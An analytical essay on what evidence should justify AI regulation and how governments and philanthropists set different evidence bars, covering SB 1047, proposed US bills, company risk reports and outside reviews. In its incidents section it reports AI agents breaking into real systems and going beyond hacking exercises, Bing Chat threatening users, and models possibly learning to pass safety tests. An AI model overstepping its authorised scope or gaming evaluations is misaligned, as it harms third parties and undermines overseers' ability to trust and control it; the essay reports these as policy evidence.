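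## The evidence demanded before governments regulate AI

A government needs a law to stop companies from releasing dangerous AI models, and opponents of such laws often say the evidence is too weak. They have some reason to ask for more evidence than governments needed to found an AI safety institute. Complying with an unnecessary law may cost companies far more than taxpayers would lose on an unnecessary institute, and the law may also delay useful products.

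### California's bill and its critics

The argument intensified in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

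*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects the critics' demands for evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", though he also said California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, first wanted to know AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani said governments should require a high standard of evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal" policies.

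Some of these demands are much easier to meet than others. Nobody can observe mass casualties from AI until it is too late to prevent them, but researchers can measure some marginal risks in advance, for example by comparing volunteers who have an AI model with volunteers who have only web search.

The critics were largely right about the evidence at the time. Transformer, a publication on AI policy that favoured regulation, conceded that nobody had yet seen AI help amateurs design biological weapons or carry out catastrophic cyber-attacks.

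They were also right that premature rules can do harm. A rule may aim at the wrong target, for example by covering expensive models when a cheaper, specialised one is more dangerous. Transformer argued that it was too early to write specific danger signs into law, because nobody knew enough about which abilities to look for or how to test for them. Rules can also delay products that save lives. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

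### Tobacco, fossil fuels and delay

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and new kinds of disaster leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch. Nine successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%.

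Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues set these quotations beside one from Lofgren's letter, remove the topic from each, and invite readers to guess which is about AI.

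The evidence of harm was much stronger in 1965 than in 2024, although the quotations sound alike. By 1965 researchers had followed large numbers of smokers for years, and the US Surgeon General had reported that male smokers were nine or ten times as likely as male non-smokers to get lung cancer. That is close to the tenfold effect that Glasziou and colleagues would accept without a trial. The doctor was asking Congress to wait for evidence it already had. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe.

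Climate change is a better comparison, because most of the harm lay in the future and scientists had to rely on models to predict it. But they had measured the rise in carbon dioxide and understood why it traps heat, whereas there is no equally well-tested theory of how an AI system would escape human control.

The examples are also one-sided. Casper and colleagues mention tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, which were all real dangers. But people were also right to ask for better evidence before the invasion of Iraq. The historical cases show that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not how often it is one.

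The companies' motives also differ. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while the heads of some AI companies say theirs might be. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) accepts this limit to the analogy but suggests that AI companies stress the danger so that regulators will rely on them for guidance. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 researchers who asked for a high standard of evidence had company ties that their article did not disclose. The researchers should have disclosed these ties, but the omission does not make their argument wrong.

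### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The researchers accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these reveal more about the risks.

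They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine. Britain and the United States each met one, because each had an AI safety institute.

This argument is a good answer to people who want more evidence but oppose any rule that would produce it. It is less convincing as a defence of SB 1047, which combined process rules with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Some of the 15 goals also do more than gather information. One would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors', which could make it easier to sue a company that does less about safety than the others.

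Bommasani and a partly different group of co-authors, including Arvind Narayanan, took a similar position in 2025. They still wanted research on marginal risk but wrote that policymakers should not stay idle while waiting for it. They recommended monitoring harm after release, protecting outside researchers from legal action and requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had exploited scientific uncertainty. Their main remaining difference with Casper and colleagues is over testing before release. Bommasani's group would encourage it through incentives, while Casper's suggests that governments could require independent tests.

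The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that after SB 1047, state bills on advanced AI focused more on transparency and less on liability. California passed one of them, SB 53, in 2025.

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. According to the second edition, published in February 2026, governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

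An if-then commitment can ease the dilemma by setting out in advance what a company must do if its models gain a particular dangerous ability. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer would have to show that determined users could not get such advice from it. Until a model had that ability, the developer would only have to make a plan and keep testing.

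The benefit comes from avoiding delay. Suppose there is a 5% chance that models will become able to cause a $100 billion disaster, and that once they can, the disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year until a rule takes effect. If lawmakers start work only at that point, need 24 months to pass a law and give companies another 18 months to comply, the expected cost of the delay is

0.05 × 0.02 × 3.5 × $100 billion = $350 million

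With these invented figures, preparing the rule in advance is worthwhile if the planning and testing cost less than $350 million in total. A substantive rule that cost companies $1 billion a year from the start would not be worthwhile.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. *AI Snake Oil*, their 2024 book, which Casper and colleagues quote, calls such estimates "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate them.

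In an essay the same year, they considered three ways to estimate a probability. One is to count similar past events, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Another is to calculate the probability from a well-tested model, as engineers do for nuclear plants, but there is no such model of AI. The third is expert judgement, but nobody can check whether an expert is good at forecasting something that has never happened. The experts' estimates vary widely, and some are very high. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports an estimate from a leading researcher at a company building AI.

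The lack of good data behind estimates of AI risk is a strong objection to the budgets that economists such as Jones calculate, which depend heavily on the estimated risk. It is a weaker objection to cheap measures that would be worthwhile across most of the range of experts' estimates. It also counts against confident claims that the risk is negligible, since those have no better data behind them.

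In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They favour many kinds of defence against AI risks and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected. A government can see the value of some of these defences without knowing the probability of extinction, because secure software and good pandemic preparations are useful anyway.

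They also want better evidence on whether AI could speed up its own development by automating AI research. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which is sensible because a negative result in this field can go out of date within months.

### Incidents, tests and outside reviews

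Much more evidence of AI systems causing harm has emerged since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) cites the attack as a sign of worse to come.

Anthropic found similar but smaller incidents in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models entered real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It later searched 481 million and found no others as serious as the four.

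Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%.

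Behaviour this common can be studied in a randomized trial. Researchers would need about 190 runs with a new safeguard and 190 without it to find out whether it halves the rate. By the same formula, detecting a halving of a catastrophe's 1% yearly risk would take about 4,700 years of observation in each arm. The trial of AI behaviour would measure a proxy for catastrophe, though, and a safeguard that works in a hacking exercise might fail elsewhere.

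People disagree about what the incidents mean. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate that the summer's incidents, together with whistleblowers' accounts, showed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Anthropic had written to Congress that its own incidents were best understood as resulting from a misconfiguration. It later walked the letter back, according to Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints about the company appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet but not why it attacked what it found there. Still, none of the incidents came close to a catastrophe, so they are much better evidence that models can escape their developers' control than that models could threaten humanity.

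Companies also publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm anyway. It rated the risk as low, up from very low in its previous report, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

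Anthropic's argument resembles a nuclear risk assessment, in which several things must go wrong to cause a disaster. But nuclear engineers can count how often generators fail, while many of its steps rest on judgement. The chance of three independent "unlikely" failures all happening is 1 in 1,000 if "unlikely" means 1 in 10, but 1 in a million if it means 1 in 100.

In October, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods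 would detect a higher risk. This is worrying because limited abilities will stop keeping the risk low as models improve, and the company's methods might not detect the change.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

METR reached similar verdicts on a different danger, AI automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that the company's evidence did not establish this, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that these models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

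METR had much better access for the November review, but the public did not see most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Officials who bought Tamiflu relied on trials that outside reviewers had not fully seen. METR's reviewers did see the evidence, but everyone else has to trust their reading of it.

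More access would not solve the whole problem. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model that does well on a safety test may simply have learned in training how to pass it.

### What the American bills would require

Opinion in Washington shifted after April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trump administration officials had until then spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. No catastrophe had occurred, so the officials were responding to evidence of what a model could do.

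*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three substantial proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | What the law would demand |
|---|---|---|
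| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meeting government safety standards before internal or outside use |

The MONITOR and SAFE proposals would bring AI regulation closer to that of medicines, where a company needs permission before it can sell a drug. Drug regulators can ask for trials that measure whether patients recover, but an AI regulator would have to decide what counts as enough evidence that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's summer models would have passed if the standard were an independent expert's best guess that the risk is low, but they and perhaps every other advanced model would have failed if it were evidence strong enough to rule out misalignment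 with confidence.

A bill can also put the burden of proof on the government. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Mowshowitz relays a similar criticism from Calvin, that the draft seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model.

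Who does the testing affects how trustworthy the evidence is. Private testers may hesitate to fail a company that could hire someone else next time, while government testers need enough skilled staff to keep up with every new model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different proposal, suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent as long as there are only about five leading companies.

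The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how quickly companies increase their models' abilities, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The White House has given the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

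## Why governments and philanthropists set different evidence bars

Philanthropists' reputation for demanding better evidence than governments do comes largely from GiveWell, an American non-profit that recommends where to donate in global health and poverty. GiveWell looks for promising programmes mainly in academic research, especially new randomized trials and Cochrane reviews, but it doesn't rely on trials alone. Other philanthropists have deliberately chosen to act on much weaker evidence.

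### How GiveWell uses trials

GiveWell often adjusts trial results. Its *How we work, #3* (2023) describes a review by the economist Michael Kremer and his team, which pooled studies of water treatment and found that it cut deaths among young children by about 30%. GiveWell thought this was more than cleaner water could plausibly achieve. It pooled five trials of chlorination with at least a year of follow-up, excluded a sixth whose result it did not believe, and estimated a 12% reduction in deaths.

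The sixth trial had found a 63% fall in deaths, although chlorination was only 18 percentage points more common in the treated group than in the control group, according to GiveWell's *Footnotes for "How we work, #3"*. If chlorination protected only the additional children who drank treated water, and they faced average risks, preventing all their deaths would have cut the total by just 18%. GiveWell admits that excluding a study because of its result is unorthodox. This can discard true results along with false ones, but here it made the programme look worse and so was unlikely to waste donors' money.

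Other grants depend mostly on judgement. GiveWell funded a charity, Evidence Action, to help Zambia's government adopt a combined HIV and syphilis test for pregnant women. Staff guessed that the government had an 80% chance of adopting the test with help, and a 50% chance of adopting it about a year later without help. They also guessed that 70% of infected women would get treatment with help, compared with 45% without it. GiveWell published predictions that it can check, but it will never see what would have happened without the grant.

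Some of the inputs are moral judgements. GiveWell decided that sparing a child a lifetime with clubfoot, a painful condition that limits movement, is a quarter as valuable as preventing a young child's death. At about $1,200 per case, treatment therefore costs about $4,800 for the equivalent of one death prevented. GiveWell thinks there is only a 50% chance that the true value lies between an eighth and a third, which would put the cost between $3,600 and $9,600.

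GiveWell also has two evidence bars. *Changes to our top charity criteria and a new giving option* (2022) reserves the "top charity" label for programmes that are very likely to do a lot of good and that GiveWell has already funded on a large scale for at least a year. GiveWell's other grants need only a high expected value. Deworming lost the label because it has only a small chance of greatly raising children's later incomes, but GiveWell still considered it worth funding.

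In 2025, 71% of the $427 million that GiveWell directed went to programmes other than its top charities. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* attributes this to the top charities' funding needs that year rather than a lower opinion of them. Some of that 71% paid for well-studied measures, so the figure does not measure how much went to weakly supported ones.

Other charity recommenders also differ in their evidence standards. The Life You Can Save's *Evidence quality* gives its top score to programmes backed by well-conducted trials or thorough research reviews, while Giving What We Can's *2024 Inclusion criteria* accepts public "evidence and/or reasoning".

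### Betting on rare successes

GiveWell helped create Open Philanthropy, a funder with a very different approach. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

In 2016 Open Philanthropy set out what it called "hits-based giving". It was willing to fund projects that were more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the rare successes were big enough. In its example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Strong evidence usually takes time and money to produce, so a funder who insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored.

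The comparison depends on the 10% chance of success. GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so $1 million would save about 200 lives there. A $1 million grant that might prevent 5,000 deaths does better only if its chance of success is above 4%. A funder who mistakes a 1% chance for a 10% chance will prefer the worse grant, and even a long run of failures would do little to show which estimate was right.

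Open Philanthropy supported its case with past successes, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which led to the Green Revolution in farming, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. These examples show that large successes happen but not how often, because nobody has a comparable list of failed bets.

The organisation knew that this approach could excuse poor judgement. It advised staff to study a field deeply, consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the best, and seek out opposing views. It also acknowledged that staff were friends with some of the people they consulted or funded, but thought that excluding them would mean losing some of its best ideas. That may be true, but consulting and funding friends makes outside checks more important.

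Coefficient Giving still describes hits-based giving as central to its work. It has also set aside $175 million in 2026 for grants that GiveWell recommends. It therefore funds malaria prevention based on trial evidence and AI safety research based on arguments.

### Who wants trials of AI safety work?

No prominent funder appears to require trials of AI safety work. GiveWell does not recommend such work, but only because it specialises in health and poverty. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff note that governments and foundations increasingly ask for trials or similar studies in fields such as health care, education and development. They write that useful feedback is limited in work on extreme AI risks because some of the harms lie in the future.

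A post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, comes close to demanding trials. *Longtermism and uncertainty* argues that human extinction by AI should get much less weight than the health of poor people or climate change, because nobody can run trials of efforts to influence the far future. But nobody can run a trial of climate policy on the whole planet either. The post's real objection is that the danger from AI is much less certain than the danger from climate change, and a trial of AI safety work would not resolve that uncertainty.

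A more common request is for feedback of some kind. *On 'Why Global Poverty?' and Arguments from Unobservable Impacts* quotes the writer Jeff Kaufman's view that people succeed when they can see the results of their actions, and otherwise tend to go in random directions. The post replies that observing results is different from having good reason to expect them. That is true, but people who cannot observe results find it hard to notice when their reasons are bad.

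Some critics have the opposite complaint. In *Debate about Effective Altruism*, Crary (2024) objects that the movement takes a narrow view of evidence by relying on randomized trials and measures from welfare economics to pick cheap programmes. The argument that AI safety should not need trials because governments do without them therefore addresses a demand that hardly anyone makes. It also does not address Kaufman's objection, because a government programme can get plenty of feedback without a trial.

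### Reasons for governments to accept less

Protection against a pandemic or an asteroid is a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay, so everyone is tempted to let others pay, and voluntary giving tends to supply too little. This is a good reason for governments to fund protection, but not for them to accept weaker evidence that it works, because its effectiveness doesn't depend on who funds it.

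The bar should fall when nobody else will act. Suppose a measure costs C, prevents harm worth B if it works, has a chance p of working, and has a chance q of getting the money from someone else anyway. Ignoring what the other funder would do with the money it saved, paying for the measure is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × p × B > C

If a measure costs $10 million and could prevent $1 billion of harm, a funder of last resort should pay for it if the chance of success is above 1%. A funder who thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody else would pay should require a chance of success above 5%. National governments are often the funders of last resort for preventing smallpox attacks or nuclear theft, partly because only they have the relevant intelligence.

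Governments are also responsible for a whole population. If GiveWell cannot judge a programme, it can fund mosquito nets instead. If a health ministry declines to judge the threat of smallpox, it is still deciding how much protection the country will have.

Governments can survive more failures than charities because they can raise taxes. A programme that wastes $1 billion costs each American household about $8, but the same loss would bankrupt most charities. Governments can also compel people to act, which can make a measure more effective. Switzerland, for example, required shelter space in new housing, whereas a foundation could only have offered to pay for it.

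Some apparent disagreements about evidence are about what else the money could buy. A measure that costs $1 million per life saved easily passes a US agency's cost-benefit test, but it costs 200 times as much per life as GiveWell's top charities, so an agency could fund it and a philanthropist could reject it even if they agreed about the evidence.

Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package against global catastrophes would cost about $2.2 million per expected American life saved. Worldwide, it would save an expected 5 million lives at about $80,000 each, before any discounting. A donor who accepted their risk estimates, but counted only people alive today and valued them all equally, should still choose mosquito nets as long as net programs need money. An American official with a special duty to Americans could reasonably choose the package.

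### Reasons for governments to demand more

The powers that let governments act on weak evidence are also reasons to be careful. Unlike donors who lose confidence in GiveWell, taxpayers cannot stop paying for a stockpile they think is useless. Governments also make larger mistakes, which are hard to stop because every programme gains staff, suppliers and beneficiaries who want it to continue. For example, Congress kept funding the literacy programme Even Start after an evaluation found no benefit.

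Governments have the most reason to require strong evidence when they restrict liberty. A quarantine or ban almost certainly harms people now to prevent something that may never happen. Most of those people did not individually agree to it, and some will lose far more than others. Testing wastewater for new viruses costs each taxpayer only a little, so officials can reasonably start it on much weaker evidence than they would need to close schools.

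### What foundations are for

The political theorist Rob Reich argues in his book *Just Giving* (2018) that large foundations are hard to reconcile with democracy because they let rich people influence public life without answering to voters or customers. Taxpayers help pay for this, since a wealthy American who gives away $1 million can save roughly $350,000 in income tax.

Reich thinks this lack of accountability can still be useful. Companies need to make money fairly soon, and politicians want results before the next election. A foundation can support a risky social experiment for decades and let voters and their representatives decide whether government should adopt it. The Carnegie Corporation roughly fit this pattern when it supported research on Soviet nuclear weapons before Congress created Nunn-Lugar.

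On Reich's view, foundations should accept weaker evidence than governments at the start, then help produce better evidence before anyone expands the programme. A tax-subsidised foundation that funds only proven programmes would give up its main justification. But Reich's argument works less well for rare catastrophes, because foundations' experiments do not show whether they have prevented one.

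Some philanthropists also have good reasons to be strict about evidence. A family in Malawi that receives a useless health product cannot vote out the American donors who chose it. A trial partly makes up for this by measuring whether the product helped. GiveWell also advises tens of thousands of donors who cannot check its work in detail, and it concluded after asking for feedback that most of them wanted confidence as well as high impact. A billionaire who spends his own fortune has not promised anyone that confidence, though he still owes some care to the people his grants affect.

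### Blame, contractors and votes

Officials could defend any of these reasons in public, but the reasons do not explain everything governments do. An official who rejects a security measure shortly before an attack may lose her job. If she approves a useless one, the cost is spread over millions of taxpayers and nobody can easily prove it was useless. Fear of blame is strongest after a disaster, and it probably contributed to overspending on homeland security after 2001. Contractors also lobby for measures they can sell, and secrecy makes claims about those measures harder to check.

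Before a disaster, the incentives are often the opposite. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending with presidential election results across more than 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and national swings in each election. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, brought no significant gain.

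By one estimate, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. A 1% increase in relief over four years would cost $122 million and win about 4,500 votes out of 100 million. But only direct payments to individuals seemed to win votes, not relief for shared needs such as clearing debris.

Preparedness did reduce damage. A 1% increase in preparedness over two election cycles, which would cost $6.7 million, was followed by a 0.105% fall in damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so each dollar saved

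(0.00105 × $47 billion) ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

Flood defences last for more than one cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness saves about $15 in total, after allowing for wear and a 4% interest rate. On these averages, a president who moved $27,000 from relief to preparedness would lose one vote and prevent about $400,000 of damage.

The $15 figure is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on damage implies a saving of roughly $1.60 to $13 per dollar in the first cycle alone. The study was not an experiment, although it accounted for the tendency of damage to fall back after a bad year. And because the figure is an average, the next project might save less than the projects governments had already chosen. But even the bottom of the range is above $1, and the government was spending little on preparedness. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average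 of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief, about 16 times as much.

The gap grew over time. The table gives federal spending per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars:

| Election | Relief | Preparedness, without post-2001 style firefighting grants | Preparedness, with those grants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $1.02 |
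| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $1.22 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $1.75 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $3.55 |

Most of the firefighting grants before the 2004 election were related to terrorism, so the attacks of 2001 raised total preparedness spending while spending on floods, hurricanes and earthquakes fell by two thirds. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told the researchers that the earlier shift towards relief came partly from criticism that focused on failures to help victims after an earthquake in 1989 and a hurricane in 1992.

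In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that voters value relief but not prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and only 20% wanted the reverse. Most still favoured prevention after reading arguments for relief. The sample was not random, and respondents did not have to give anything up to favour prevention, but voters also passed ballot measures on disaster prevention as often as other measures.

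Both studies could be right. Voters may like prevention but rarely hear about it, since the news rarely covers floods that didn't happen. They also cannot see how much worse a flood would have been without the new defences. Politicians may also misread voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research finding that state legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. If lack of information is the problem, publishing estimates of the damage each project prevents might help more than trying to change what voters want.

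### Which differences are reasonable

A difference in evidence bars is easier to defend if it would exist even if nobody's job, contract or reputation depended on it. Governments would still stockpile smallpox drugs based on animal studies, because human efficacy trials are impossible without an outbreak and no charity is likely to build the stockpile. They would still pay more to protect their own citizens than GiveWell pays to save a child abroad, though people who care equally about everyone may reject that priority. GiveWell could still insist on strong evidence for its top charities, because it promises donors confidence and has other good uses for their money.

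It is much harder to believe that disinterested officials would spend 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness. Some relief is necessary however well a country prepares, and Healy and Malhotra do not claim to know the ideal balance. But the low spending on preparedness owes more to politics than to doubts about the evidence. Accepting a security measure because an attack was recent also owes more to politics than to evidence, unless the attack revealed something new about the danger.

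Philanthropists' evidence bars are also partly accidental. A reply in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* guesses that AI safety has no such evaluator partly because the field is young and results take a long time to appear, which are good reasons to accept weak evidence. The reply also suggests that people in this close-knit field share their opinions of projects privately, that publishing criticism of colleagues is uncomfortable, and that large funders have little incentive to publish their analyses. A funder can accept weak evidence for an early bet and still publish its reasons, so that people outside its circle can find the mistakes.

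## Whether the government precedents apply to AI safety

Hardly any funder demands trials of AI safety work, but the usual reply to that demand still matters, because if it succeeded it could excuse the field from milder requests for evidence too. Set out in steps, the argument from precedent is:

1. Governments pay to prevent catastrophes without trial evidence that their measures work.
2. They are reasonable to do so.
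3. AI safety work resembles those measures in the ways that matter.
4. So funders should not require trial evidence for AI safety work.

The opening claim is true, give or take the trials of Tamiflu in ordinary influenza. The argument stands or falls on the next two.

### Who makes the argument, and who disputes it

Published arguments for making AI policy without trial evidence tend to be incomplete. One example is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues note that medicine often puts trials first, but they consider the science of AI too immature for that. They therefore also count historical comparisons, models, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system fail as evidence. Immaturity is an odd reason to look beyond trials, because a trial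 can show that a drug works before anyone knows why, whereas a simulation is only as good as the theory behind it. The rarity of catastrophes is a better reason, and it will still apply when the science is mature.

Bommasani and colleagues add that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. They are right, but the prediction rests on physics that experiments had already tested. It also covers only the damage from an explosion, not how likely a war is or whether a particular safeguard would prevent one.

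Shulman and Thornley put AI into the same cost-benefit analysis as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. No event has killed 5 billion people, so they cannot estimate any of the three risks from historical frequencies. They rely instead on near misses, statistical models and trends, and argue that a risk often only has to exceed some low value to justify spending. But they call the AI estimates the most speculative because, when they wrote, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already existed and human-level AI did not.

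Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the main objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that the methods used for asteroids do not carry over to AI. In *The Scope of Longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes the related argument that options whose main benefits lie in the far future are rarer than longtermists suppose. He accepts that NASA's asteroid search was one of these options, but considers such cases special.

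*Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers 2025) set off a long online argument about this. One commenter, Trammell, replied that a donor can always give to asteroid monitoring, so the special case is available to anyone with money to give. Another, Karthik Tadepalli, objected that most longtermists prioritise AI, and that defending their choice with asteroids looks like retreating to an easier claim. Trammell answered that he was not defending AI work, and the two agree that a good case for monitoring asteroids does not by itself support anything else.

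### A biased sample of precedents

Governments can fund things unwisely, so each decision has to be judged by what officials could have known at the time. By that standard, the asteroid surveys, the first Nunn-Lugar money and the smallpox drug were justified. Britain's Tamiflu purchase and FEMA's evacuation plan were not, because officials could have obtained better evidence first. Much of the American security spending after 2001 was also unjustified, because it would have been worth its cost only if attacks were implausibly frequent.

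Advocates naturally cite the successes. Bommasani and colleagues offer pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as rules that supported both innovation and public trust. These examples show that good rules are possible, but not how often rules turn out well. Researchers can count the lives that seat belts save because car crashes are common, but nobody can do the same for a rule against nuclear terrorism.

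The sample is also skewed in the other direction, because it contains only measures that governments paid for. It can reveal wasted money but not the harm done when nobody bought protection. The shortage of masks in American hospitals when COVID-19 arrived shows how large that harm can be.

The precedents still support a narrower claim, that governments can reasonably act without trials if they first collect what evidence they can and if the measure is worth its price under assumptions that informed people find plausible. The precedents apply to AI safety work only if it resembles the cases that met this standard.

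### How AI compares with the older hazards

| Measure | Is the hazard's frequency known? | Can parts of the measure be tested? | Can progress be counted? | Did later evidence support the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid surveys and deflection | Yes, within a range | Yes, including one real deflection | Yes, objects found | Mostly, though risk estimates moved a lot |
| Smallpox drugs | No | Yes, in animals and in mpox patients | Doses only | Not in mpox; unknown for smallpox |
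| Influenza drugs | Roughly | Yes, in ordinary influenza | Doses only | For shorter illness; unclear for severe cases |
| Nunn-Lugar | No | Some, such as border checks | Yes, weapons and sites | For dismantling; unknown for theft |
| Shelters and evacuation | No | Yes for shelters, partly for evacuation | Yes, spaces and plans | For shielding; evacuation plans stayed unfinished |
| Security rules | Not for the largest attacks | Some | Poorly | For a few, such as cockpit doors |
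| AI safety research | No | Yes, many times over | Yes, but the scores are hard to interpret | Some flaws fixed; too early for catastrophe |
| AI regulation | No | Some, such as safeguards and audits | Compliance only | Too early |

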